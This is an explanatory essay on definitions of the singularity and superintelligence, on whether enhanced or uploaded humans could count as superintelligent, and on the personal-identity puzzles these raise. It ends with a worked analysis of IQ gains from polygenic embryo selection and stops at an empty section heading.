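# Must superintelligence be non-human, and can the singularity happen without enhanced humans?

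## What do "superintelligence", "singularity" and "human enhancement" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which technology produces minds much smarter than any human being, and those minds take over the work of making further progress. In most accounts the new minds are computers that improve themselves. In others they are people with altered genes, people with brain implants, or people so closely tied to machines that the two think as one. Writers therefore disagree about whether such a mind has to be a machine, and about whether machines could get that far while human beings stay much as they are. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from the words, because "singularity" in particular has stood for several claims that can be true or false separately.

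### From Good's machine to Vinge's four routes

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, though later writers dispute that inference. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century.

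The definition is demanding. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else falls well short of it. The definition also excludes all humans, even those enhanced by surgery or genetic engineering, because Good wrote "machine" and did not use the word to include people. Whether a human could qualify later became an open question.

In this tradition, an intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which smarter minds make still smarter minds, faster each time. A superintelligence is a kind of mind, and it could exist without an explosion. This would happen if engineers built a mind far beyond any human one, but the next step up was so much harder that even the new mind needed longer for it than people had needed for the last.

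The computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the word "singularity" popular, and with it a wider idea of where the new minds might come from. The coming change, wrote Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, would be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, and its cause would be the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. The essay names four ways to get there:

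- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities.
- Interfaces between computers and people become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Of the four routes on this list, only the computer route leaves people out. In the network and interface routes, people remain working parts of the new mind, an approach Vinge called intelligence amplification, or IA. He thought IA was very likely the easier way to reach superhuman intelligence. He reasoned that the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings, so building on human abilities should be easier than first working out what a human mind is and then building a machine that matches it. The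 biological route differs from the other three, which depend on better computer hardware. Vinge based his predicted date on the hardware trend, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), a message to a mailing list five years later, repeated the four mechanisms and added that advances in biotechnology might have only an indirect connection with Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips.

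Vinge also distinguished two ways of being smarter than a human. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a person's that runs faster, say a million times faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in quality that speed alone can't produce. Vinge gives the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might live through a thousand years of a dog's life without a single human insight.

### What counts as a superintelligence, and as an enhanced human

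The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the definition of superintelligence closest to current usage, and unlike Good's, it is not restricted to machines. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include social skills and wisdom as well as scientific creativity. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and what it runs on. Bostrom's examples are a digital computer, a set of networked computers, and cultured cortical tissue (brain tissue grown outside a body).

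Bostrom's definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which people often propose as existing superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom denies that they are intellects and points out that they do worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". This makes Vinge's networks of computers and their users a borderline case. A network that only produced more and better research would be a very good institution, but to be a superintelligence it would have to think and respond as one mind.

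Human enhancement means raising a person's mental ability above the natural human range by genetic, surgical, pharmaceutical or computing means. The limits of the term are unclear. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a Ph.D. and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he treated this as an early form of intelligence amplification. He also counted every improvement in people's access to information as, in some sense, a gain over natural intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist best known for predicting when the singularity will happen, goes further in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), where he describes putting language and purpose into machines as "a way of us expanding who we are".

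If that counts as enhancement, then everyone with a telephone is enhanced, and so is everyone in a society that has built an AI. The singularity then could not happen without enhanced humans, simply because of how the term is defined. A more useful definition distinguishes changing the person from using a tool. Enhanced humans have changed brains or brains connected directly to a computer, while unenhanced humans have ordinary brains and may use AI as an outside tool, like a library or a calculator. This distinction is not perfectly sharp, but it does not settle the question in advance.

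The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune quotes alongside Kurzweil, warns that after too many changes, the person who remains may not be the one who chose to be enhanced. Very extensive enhancement might then be closer to replacing someone than to improving them.

### One word, several claims

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get Vinge's idea a proper critical hearing. As Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, recounts, he invited 34 people to comment, thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2000) later published comments from the exchange under the same title. Bostrom's comment begins by complaining that authors mean different things by "the singularity", and that sometimes one author means different things on different occasions. He separates three:

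- Verticality: technological development becomes extremely fast at some point in time.
- Superintelligence: someone creates superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: there is a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom also calls this the "prediction horizon".

Vinge seems to believe all of them, Bostrom observes, but it is unclear whether all of them belong to the definition. Suppose progress becomes vertical and superintelligence arrives, and yet people turn out to have foreseen a fair amount of what happened next. Was there no singularity, or was there one whose nature Vinge had got wrong? Bostrom calls this a purely verbal question, though one worth settling so that people stop talking past one another. (He doubted Unpredictability himself and thought it a poor thing to build into a definition.)

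Bostrom's claim about superintelligence mentions only *artificial* intelligence, which is narrower than both Vinge's list and Bostrom's own definition from the same year. The difference is probably unimportant. Later in the same comment, he allows that the first superintelligences, of a weak sort, might be "uploads", copies of outstanding human brains running on fast computers. Taken strictly, though, the word "artificial" would mean that a world transformed by superhumanly clever people had not had a singularity, which contradicts Vinge.

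Vinge's answers in the exchange make clear that he regarded superintelligence as the basic claim. In a passage that Hanson quoted back to the list, he described verticality as just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. He reduced his own thesis to two statements, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. The second statement is much milder than Bostrom's Unpredictability.

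Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, sorted the same material by school of thought in an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes well beyond it.

The core claim of Accelerating Change, Kurzweil's school, is that technological progress speeds up because advances in technology help produce further advances. It follows, on this view, that people who judge by the change they have already seen will expect too little. In the strong version, the growth follows smooth curves, usually exponential, and forecasters can use them to predict when AI will arrive.

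Vinge's school, Event Horizon, holds that humans have been the smartest minds on the planet for the last hundred thousand years, and that once technology produces smarter ones, the future will be strange in a way that new gadgets alone could not make it. The smarter minds could come from AI or from brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it). The strong version holds that only someone as smart as a superhuman mind could know what it would do, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable.

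The Intelligence Explosion school descends from Good. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong version claims that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Improvements multiply if that average is above one and die out if it is below. Starting from a hundred improvements, an average of 1.1 gives about 260 in the tenth round, while an average of 0.9 gives about 35.

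The core claims support one another. If technology is speeding up, it will improve on the human brain sooner than people expect. The improved minds will then speed it up further, and a world shaped by those minds will be harder to imagine than one with better gadgets. The strong claims, however, contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon view, on which no such prediction is possible, and the strong Intelligence Explosion view, on which progress will stop following the old curve once smarter minds are doing the work. Those two views also contradict each other, because the prediction that intelligence will shoot upward until it nears physical limits is itself a quite definite claim about what lies past the horizon.

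Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* gives a longer list of nine meanings, from self-improving technology to the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. One of them, infinite progress in finite time, is something hardly anyone believes in. A more recent philosophical paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines a singularity hypothesis as a claim that the growth of some quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will lead to a break in human history. The definition is a handy test for any claim about the singularity because the schools choose different quantities, with Kurzweil's choosing technology in general and Good's choosing intelligence.

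### Why the answer depends on the claim

For Vinge, a singularity requires minds that greatly exceed the best human ones. If ordinary people with excellent tools tripled the pace of invention, and then tripled it again, that would not qualify. In his words, "the superhumanity is the essence", and without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs by the 1950s, but Vinge thought he had ordinary progress in mind. Bostrom agreed with Vinge on the substance. He expected that mature nanotechnology, the ability to build almost anything molecule by molecule, would bring very fast progress by past standards, but no singularity without superintelligence.

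Under the Accelerating Change meaning, the same world has had a singularity. That singularity required neither superintelligence, human or non-human, nor any change to people's brains. In this sense, it is fairly easy to answer whether a singularity can happen without enhanced humans, but the answer implies nothing about superhuman minds.

The looser sense is now in wide use. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. In the speech, reprinted in *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026), he describes it as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so drastically that people find it hard to keep up. His evidence includes AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and a nearly tenfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's researchers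 produce. This is good evidence about the pace of progress, and the mathematics shows AI working at the frontier of a field. Clark introduces the idea with Vinge's sentence about greater-than-human intelligence driving progress, but his evidence does not establish that any one mind surpasses people in practically every field, as Bostrom's definition requires.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* compares this remark with a 2025 essay in which Altman described only a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguished it from an AI that rewrites its own code with no human involved. The scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives making such announcements had defined the term, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

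Vinge uses "singularity" somewhat inconsistently. In one place he calls superhumanity the essence of the singularity, and a few pages later he says the essence is the "intellectual runaway". This rarely matters, because the two would usually arrive together, but with human enhancement they might not. Suppose geneticists raised a generation of people far more intelligent than anyone now living, and those people then took thirty years over each modest improvement on themselves. There would be superhuman minds but no runaway. If the singularity is the transition that the creation of superintelligence sets off, as most of Vinge's essay suggests, this would still be a singularity, though a slow one that Good would not have called an explosion.

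It helps to set the word aside and ask separately whether an intelligence explosion takes place and whether people are enhanced. Each may or may not happen, which gives four cases.

| Case | Are people enhanced? | Is there an intelligence explosion? | What the world looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine explosion with unenhanced humans | No | Yes | AI systems build better AI systems, faster each time, while people keep ordinary brains. |
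| Enhanced humans without an explosion | Yes | No | Genetics, drugs, surgery or implants make people smarter, but the gains do not feed on themselves. |
| Both | Yes | Yes | People become smarter and a runaway takes place, in machines, in the enhanced people themselves, or in the two together. |
| Neither | No | No | People with ordinary brains go on using powerful technology, and no runaway begins. |

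## Must a superintelligence be non-human?

The usual definition of superintelligence does not exclude human beings. Physical limits allow electronic minds to improve far more than brains can, but nobody has shown that a brain could never become superintelligent. It is harder to say whether a person who became superintelligent would still be human, or even the same person.

### What the definition allows

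Like Bostrom, the philosopher David Chalmers leaves room for a human superintelligence. An early paper of his described an intelligence explosion in "machines". In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on that paper, he writes of "systems" instead, explaining in a note that he made the change because the explosion might take place in humans who enhance themselves.

The phrase "practically every field" in Bostrom's definition makes it hard for a single human to qualify. In the comments on *SRG 4*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one reader rewrote Good's 1965 argument with an "ultraintelligent person" in place of the machine. Another replied that even a person far above von Neumann could not be an expert in everything at once, because a lifetime is too short and a brain can't store enough. That is right about expertise, but it is a weak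 reason to deny that the person is superintelligent. Nobody thinks Einstein was less intelligent than a competent botanist just because he never studied plants. If "smarter in a field" means able to outdo the specialists after a reasonable period of study, which the second reader thought possible, then a human could meet the definition.

It is less clear how far above other people such a mind must be. Chalmers distinguishes a lower level, which is any intelligence greater than human, from a higher one, which is as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. He estimates that the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade, could add at most about 90 points in 300 years, which he says would reach only the lower level. Bostrom's "much smarter" seems to fall between the two. A human superintelligence just above Bostrom's threshold is fairly easy to imagine,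 but one at Chalmers's higher level is much harder.

Minds can also surpass people in different ways. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary from the same reading group, sets out the three forms in Bostrom's book:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. By "much" Bostrom means several powers of ten.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields.
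- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

The standard example of the speed form is a person whose brain has been copied into software, which nobody has yet done. If the copy ran 10,000 times faster than the original brain, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it would do about a thousand years of thinking in one working day. Its memories and tastes could be those of the person who was copied.

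Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and thought it a poor guide to what was coming. His "strong superhumanity" roughly matches Bostrom's quality form, and he used the example of a dog's mind run at high speed to argue that speed alone cannot produce it. The example is persuasive for dogs, but it applies to people only if human minds also have a limit that extra time can't overcome, and there is reason to doubt that. People, unlike dogs, write down what they learn and build on it, and in the last thousand years their work has produced calculus and quantum mechanics. That took a great many people, though, and one mind working alone might run out of ideas. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. This is not a harsh guess, because at a million times human speed the mind would experience one outside week as about 19,000 years.

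As Bostrom defines it, a collective superintelligence could consist entirely of ordinary humans with unenhanced brains. He imagines a planet with today's communications and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive at once, and Bostrom counts the resulting civilization as a loosely integrated superintelligence. His 1998 definition was stricter and excluded the scientific community because he did not consider it an intellect.

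Such a crowd might achieve less than we would expect from its size. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, working from four lists of significant advances, found that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much. The commenter blamed bad organization. A researcher who had worked on graphene replied that scientists had already done the easy experiments, and doubted that science could keep up its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. On either explanation, a million times as many people would produce much less than a million times the progress.

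Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to picture, since nobody has met an example. Bostrom reasons from minds that lack abilities most humans have. Chimpanzees lack complex language, and neither more time nor more chimpanzees would supply it. Some people with otherwise normal minds cannot recognize a simple tune, apparently because they lack specialized circuitry that most people have. So there may be mental talents that no human has and that would require different wiring but no extra computing power. Bostrom writes that people would become superintelligent if they gained a set of new faculties as valuable as language, so the superintelligences in this example are enhanced people.

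Not everyone uses "weak" and "strong" as Vinge did. In *Superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, a "strong" superintelligence is one that does not share the architecture of the human brain, and "weak" sometimes means one developed from humans. A genetically altered person with entirely new powers of thought would be strong by Vinge's standard but weak by this one. Under the entry's usage, every strong superintelligence is non-human, but only by definition.

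### Neurons and electronics

The physical argument for machine superintelligence starts with what minds are made of. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a list of ten advantages that Bostrom, in his book, expects digital minds to have. The table gives the main ones.

| Property | Human brain | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of a single component | About 200 cycles a second | About 2 billion cycles a second |
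| Speed of internal signals | 120 metres a second or less | Up to the speed of light, 300 million metres a second |
| Largest volume that allows a round trip in under 10 milliseconds | About 0.11 cubic metres | About 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres |
| Number of components | Just under 100 billion neurons, limited by the skull and the body's energy supply | Can fill a warehouse or more |
| Working memory | Four or five items at a time | Could be much larger |
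| Copying | Slow, and each child starts without its parents' knowledge | Fast and exact, with all skills included |
| Editing | Very difficult in living tissue | Easy to try out and compare |

The volumes follow from the signal speeds. A ten-millisecond round trip allows five milliseconds each way, in which a nerve signal travels at most 60 centimetres. A sphere of that diameter has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. For electronic signals, the equivalent sphere is about the size of a dwarf planet. Because neurons fire slowly, a brain can't perform much more than a hundred sequential steps in under a second, so it does a very large number of things at once instead. Many useful computations can't easily be split up this way.

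There is strong evidence that machines have more room to grow than biological brains. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom puts the ultimate limits of machine hardware far above those of a biological cortex, even an enhanced one. He also expects enhanced people to hasten the day when machines overtake them, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a mind may not need every advantage, since strong superiority in one or two respects may be decisive.

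But the evidence does not rule out a superintelligent brain. The figures compare components, and fast components alone do not make a system intelligent. Desktop computers ran at 2 billion cycles a second in 2001, and none of them could hold a conversation. Human evolution is a better guide to what brains can do. A human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, but its neurons are not meaningfully faster. That difference in size, along with some rewiring, was enough for humans to build particle accelerators, while chimpanzees use sticks to catch termites.

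The human brain has not reached the size limit in the table either. That limit, 0.11 cubic metres, is about eighty times the volume of a human brain, though the practical limit is lower because many of the brain's fibres are much slower than 120 metres a second. Sperm whales have brains five times as large as ours, but they also show that size alone is not enough. Bostrom suspects that humans are close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilization, and that they started one because they were the first species intelligent enough to do so. He concludes that biological enhancement could probably reach at least the more modest kinds of superintelligence.

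It is hard to estimate how much computing a brain does. In 1998, Bostrom calculated an upper estimate of about 10¹⁷ operations a second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, whose work engineers already knew how to imitate, and scaled up to the whole brain. He got 10¹⁴, a thousand times lower. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain does.

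The brain does this on about 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and draws about 700 watts. By Carlsmith's figure, one such chip does as much computing as one brain but uses 35 times the power. Moravec's estimate would make the brain only about three and a half times as efficient as the chip, and Bostrom's upper estimate would make it about 3,500 times as efficient. Later chips are more efficient than the H100, but the brain is still remarkably energy-efficient. Machines have the advantage because their owners can keep adding chips and power stations, while a brain is limited by how much energy one body can supply and how much heat it can remove.

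The last rows of the table list advantages of software over living tissue, and an emulated person would share most of them. Such a person would also be fast, and easy to copy and edit. But the first emulations could not simply swap memories as copies of an AI program could, because each brain stores what it knows in its own way. Apart from that, these rows would favour non-human minds over human ones only if people stopped being human when they became software. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of non-biological systems in the long run will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely".

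### Would the enhanced person still be human?

People who ask this may want to know whether a person who became superintelligent would still be human, or whether they would still be the same individual. The answers can differ. The prince in the fairy tale is still himself after he turns into a frog, but he is no longer human. A person's identical twin is human but a different individual.

Species membership is the simplest test of belonging to humankind. Biologists commonly treat a species as a population whose members can breed with one another. By that standard, a genetically enhanced person remains human as long as he or she could have children with unenhanced people, and a brain implant makes no difference. An emulation is not human, because it is not an organism. The test is clear enough, but it depends on things that have little to do with minds. Of two people with the same thoughts,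 one could count as human and the other not because of a difference in their chromosomes.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives species more weight. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which would raise important abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He argues that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species but may have no value for members of another. A radically enhanced being might do very well by its own standards yet have lost most of what made its life worth living by human standards. For example, a mind that could see a whole chess game at a glance would get about as much from chess as an adult gets from noughts and crosses.

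One objection to Agar is that children lose pleasures in the same way when they grow up, yet few adults wish they had stayed six years old. Agar would have to reply that growing up leads to a life that human beings already know and value, whereas nobody knows what life would be like after radical enhancement. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that such a life would be worse.

Theories of personal identity differ on what has to continue for a person to survive. Chalmers explains that biological theories require the brain or the organism to continue, while psychological theories require memories and other mental states to continue, connected by the right causes. Closest-continuer theories identify the earlier person with whichever later being is most closely related to them. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 34 percent favoured a psychological view and 17 percent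 a biological one. Asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter, 38 percent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 percent towards calling it death. The survey did not cover uploading (moving a mind from a brain to a computer).

If the new mind is not conscious, none of this matters much to the person concerned. Chalmers argues that it would be conscious. Suppose that surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person would behave normally and still say they were conscious. Consciousness could vanish suddenly, but it seems very unlikely that replacing one neuron could end it. It could also fade gradually, but then some people would have lost, say, most of their colour vision and sincerely believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds that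 hard to accept as well, and concludes that full consciousness most probably remains throughout. The argument assumes that electronics can duplicate everything relevant that a neuron does. People who hold that consciousness is essentially biological can also resist the conclusion by accepting one of the strange outcomes.

Agar thinks uploading is imprudent for anyone unsure whether it would work, even someone who believes it probably would. If there is a real chance that no computer program can be conscious, as the philosopher John Searle argued, then a person who uploads may lose everything. A person who stays biological would probably have a long and good life, because a society able to upload people would also have advanced medicine. Agar's advice depends heavily on how good that biological alternative turns out to be.

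Even a conscious upload might not be the person who was scanned. Chalmers presents one argument that the person survives uploading and one that they do not. For the second, suppose that technicians scan Dave's brain without harming it and start up a digital copy. There are now two conscious beings, and it is natural to say that the biological one is Dave and the digital one is a copy. If the copy is not Dave while the original is alive, it is odd to say that destroying the original would turn the copy into Dave. This suggests that a person whose brain is destroyed during scanning dies.

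In the opposing case, surgeons replace one percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, with parts that work just as the old ones did. It is hard to believe that any one of these operations kills him, yet after the last one he is fully electronic. The surgeons could do the same work in hours, then minutes, then seconds, and there seems to be no speed at which it would start to kill him. At the limit, they replace the whole brain at once, which suggests that instant uploading is survival. The two arguments can't both be right, and Chalmers says he is unsure. He would hesitate before destructive uploading, but he is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival.

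Susan Schneider and the philosopher Joseph Corabi doubt even that. One of their objections is that somebody whose brain is in Australia and whose upload starts up in the United States would have moved without passing through anywhere in between, which ordinary objects do not do. Chalmers answers that some do. Yale University moved to New Haven in the early eighteenth century, and if it moved by decree, it did not pass through the places along the way. The example shows that some things can move this way, but the dispute is over whether a person is more like a university or an ordinary object such as a stone.

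Schneider and Corabi also object that a person could be gradually uploaded to two places at once. Both uploads could then claim an unbroken stream of consciousness, but they cannot both be the original. Chalmers has a better answer to this objection, which is that each new part in a gradual replacement has to work with the brain that remains, so it is hard to build two separate people along the way. If it could happen, it would resemble slowly dividing a conscious brain in two, which would be just as puzzling without computers.

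Whoever is right, enhancement is harder to defend than uploading. Chalmers's gradual replacement argument works because each new part does exactly what the old one did, so Dave's mind stays the same while the material changes, whereas enhancement is supposed to change the mind. Chalmers thinks it is reasonable to say that the original person survives if engineers overhaul the mind one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. But even if each stage closely resembles the one before it, the last could have almost nothing in common with the first.

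*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* describes a related conflict in the reasons transhumanists usually have for hoping to become more than human. They want to be there personally, which makes sense only if identity is a further fact beyond a person's physical and psychological traits. But they usually think this is possible because they hold the incompatible view that identity is just a matter of patterns, which technology could preserve. A transhumanist could escape the dilemma by caring about the pattern for its own sake, as people care about their children or their life's work, but that is different from hoping to live on. Chalmers similarly leans towards the view that there may be no deep fact about survival, yet finds that he cannot stop caring about his own future.

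Vinge raised this difficulty in 1993 while discussing immortality. He argued that a mind that stays at the same capacity can't live forever, because after a few thousand years it would be more like a repeating tape loop than a person. A human mind running a million times faster would reach that point in a day or two of outside time. To avoid this, the mind has to grow. The later mind would contain everything the original was and much more, but Vinge asks what "fellow-feeling" it could still have, once it had grown great enough and looked back, for the soul it started as.

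An adult has little in common with the infant he or she once was, but nobody concludes that the infant died. This comparison helps only a little, because infants normally become adults and there is no such pattern for a mind a million times larger. Vinge also expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves and to share thoughts much faster than speech allows. If he was right, it might be impossible to count the minds involved, and every test of personal identity assumes that minds can be counted.

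### Machines as descendants

Some writers accept that machines may succeed humanity and deny that this is a disaster. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) treats intelligent machines as offspring that inherit human culture without human genes. In his account, people build the machines and teach them what humanity has learned, then eventually fade away like aged parents while their children seek their own fortunes.

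The economist Robin Hanson treats trouble between people and machines as an ordinary conflict between generations. In *Meet the New Conflict, Same as the Old Conflict* (2012), a commentary to which Chalmers replied, he argues that mental capacities have long been growing and that differing generations commonly have such conflicts. He has also argued that, given enough time, biological descendants would drift away from present-day values too. A medieval villager would probably be appalled by modern views of religion, family and rank, yet the people who hold those views are the villager's descendants. Anyone who could accept descendants as strange as the machines needs a reason to reject the machines.

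Chalmers replies to Hanson that an intelligence explosion differs from the older trends Hanson cites in its speed. It might open a gap like the one between people and mice within a few centuries, which the older trends cannot be expected to do. When change is slow, each generation has time to argue with the next and teach it.

Yudkowsky gives another reason in his essay *Value Is Fragile* (2009). Human values have many parts, and he argues that losing even one of them could ruin the result. A mind with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and then repeat it forever. Ordinary children inherit most of these values with their human brains, but machines don't. Bostrom makes the same point in his book, writing that love, hate and pride are complex adaptations that nobody should expect in an AI unless its makers go to great trouble to put them there. He wrote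 this before language models, which pick up human ideas without special effort because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, though knowing what people value is different from sharing those values.

Having machine descendants also would not help people who are already alive to survive, any more than having children does. Even the most admirable descendants would be little comfort to people pushed aside to make room for them.

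The critics' case is strongest if enhanced humans would be better successors, but Vinge was not sure they would be. He feared that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because millions of years of evolution have led humans to see competition as deadly. He thought a creature built from nothing might be much more benign. The elite would be human by species or ancestry and the built creature would not, but anyone who defines humanity by shared values might have to classify them the other way round.

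## How far can genetic selection and editing raise human intelligence?

Parents can already buy a modest version of the biological route on Vinge's list. Several companies will test a couple's in vitro fertilization (IVF) embryos and predict which would grow into the most intelligent child. The companies claim a gain of about five to nine IQ points. Longreads (2026), summarizing a Mother Jones investigation, reports that some of the investors hope for children intelligent enough to outsmart the superintelligent machines they are also financing. Much larger gains would require lab-grown eggs and sperm or the editing of many genes at once, and nobody has yet made either work for human reproduction.

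### How a polygenic score works

Intelligence depends on many genes. People's DNA differs at millions of places, usually by a single chemical letter, and a great many of these variants have a tiny statistical connection with intelligence test results. A polygenic score adds these connections up. To build one, researchers collect DNA and test results from several hundred thousand people and give each variant a weight, which is their estimate of how much higher or lower its carriers score on average. They then adjust the weights, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together and the same effect would otherwise count twice. To score a new person, they multiply the number of copies of each variant (none, one or two) by its weight and add up the results. According to The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, the final score is a weighted sum or very close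 to one, and AI plays at most a supporting role.

Researchers rate a score by the share of variance it explains. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. Most scores explain little of it. The Infinitesimal cites an analysis of 813 traits in the UK Biobank, a large store of British volunteers' DNA and health data, in which the average score explained 1.6 percent. Scores for intelligence now explain much more.

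Embryo selection uses such a score during IVF. A laboratory fertilizes the woman's eggs, grows the embryos for several days, then takes a few cells from each and reads their DNA. Software calculates each embryo's score, the parents choose an embryo, and a doctor transfers it to the womb. The procedure doesn't change any DNA. It can work because each egg and each sperm carries a random half of a parent's genes, so a couple's embryos differ from one another as siblings do.

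### What choosing the best embryo is worth

The expected gain is the product of two numbers:

expected gain = (average of the best of *n* draws) × (spread of the score among siblings)

The first factor depends on the number of embryos. For random draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, the better of two is on average 0.56 above the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54.

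The other factor depends on how much siblings differ and how much of that difference the score predicts. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, which leaves half of the variance within families, so siblings vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of 15 × √0.5, or about 10.6 points. The standard deviation of their predicted IQs is 10.6 points multiplied by the square root of the share of variance the score explains.

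In September 2026 the New York company Nucleus Genomics announced a set of models named Vitruvian. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, said the intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". An article reposted by Freedom Bunker compares this claim with the company's white paper, in which the score explains about 19 percent of the variance between siblings. That gives a score spread of about 4.6 points (√0.19 × 10.6). The best of ten embryos should therefore gain about 7 points (1.54 × 4.6) over an average embryo of the same couple, and the best of five about 5 points.

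The advertised 14 points is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, this gap is twice the gain from choosing the best embryo over an average one. The formula gives a gap of 14.2 points for ten embryos and 10.8 for five. The white paper gives 14.3 and 10.8, and correctly states that choosing the top embryo over an average one is worth half the gap. The company's headline is still misleading, because without the test parents would get something like an average embryo, not the worst one.

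A 2019 study in the journal *Cell* put the gain at only about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten. By the formula, a gain of 2.5 points from five embryos implies a score that explained about 4 percent of the variance between siblings. The difference between the two estimates therefore comes from the score rather than the method. Nucleus reports a score that explains nearly five times as much of that variance, but the gain grows only with the square root of the variance explained, so it has little more than doubled.

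The same square root limits future progress. Nucleus says its score captures roughly 62 percent of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability. If that figure and the 19 percent describe the same variance, a perfect score built from common variants would explain about 31 percent, and the best of ten embryos would gain about 9 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using genetics research from 2016 and 2017, also put the upper bound at 9 points, based on estimates that common variants explain at least 33 percent of the variance in intelligence scores. Going beyond that would require finding rare variants, which is harder because few people carry any one of them.

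Real families would often gain less. A typical IVF cycle yields about five viable embryos, and the one with the best prediction may not implant or lead to a birth, as the American Society for Reproductive Medicine points out about disease screening. If each transfer succeeds half the time and parents transfer five embryos in order of Nucleus's score, highest first, the average gain among couples who have a child falls from about 5 points to about 3.

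The Flynn effect added seven points to average IQ scores in a little over twenty years. A gain of that size is small for one child but would matter more across a whole population. If every child gained seven points and the spread stayed the same, about four times as many people would score above 145. That might well speed up science, but people that smart already exist, and a superintelligence has to be much smarter than the best of them.

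### Do the scores work as well as the companies report?

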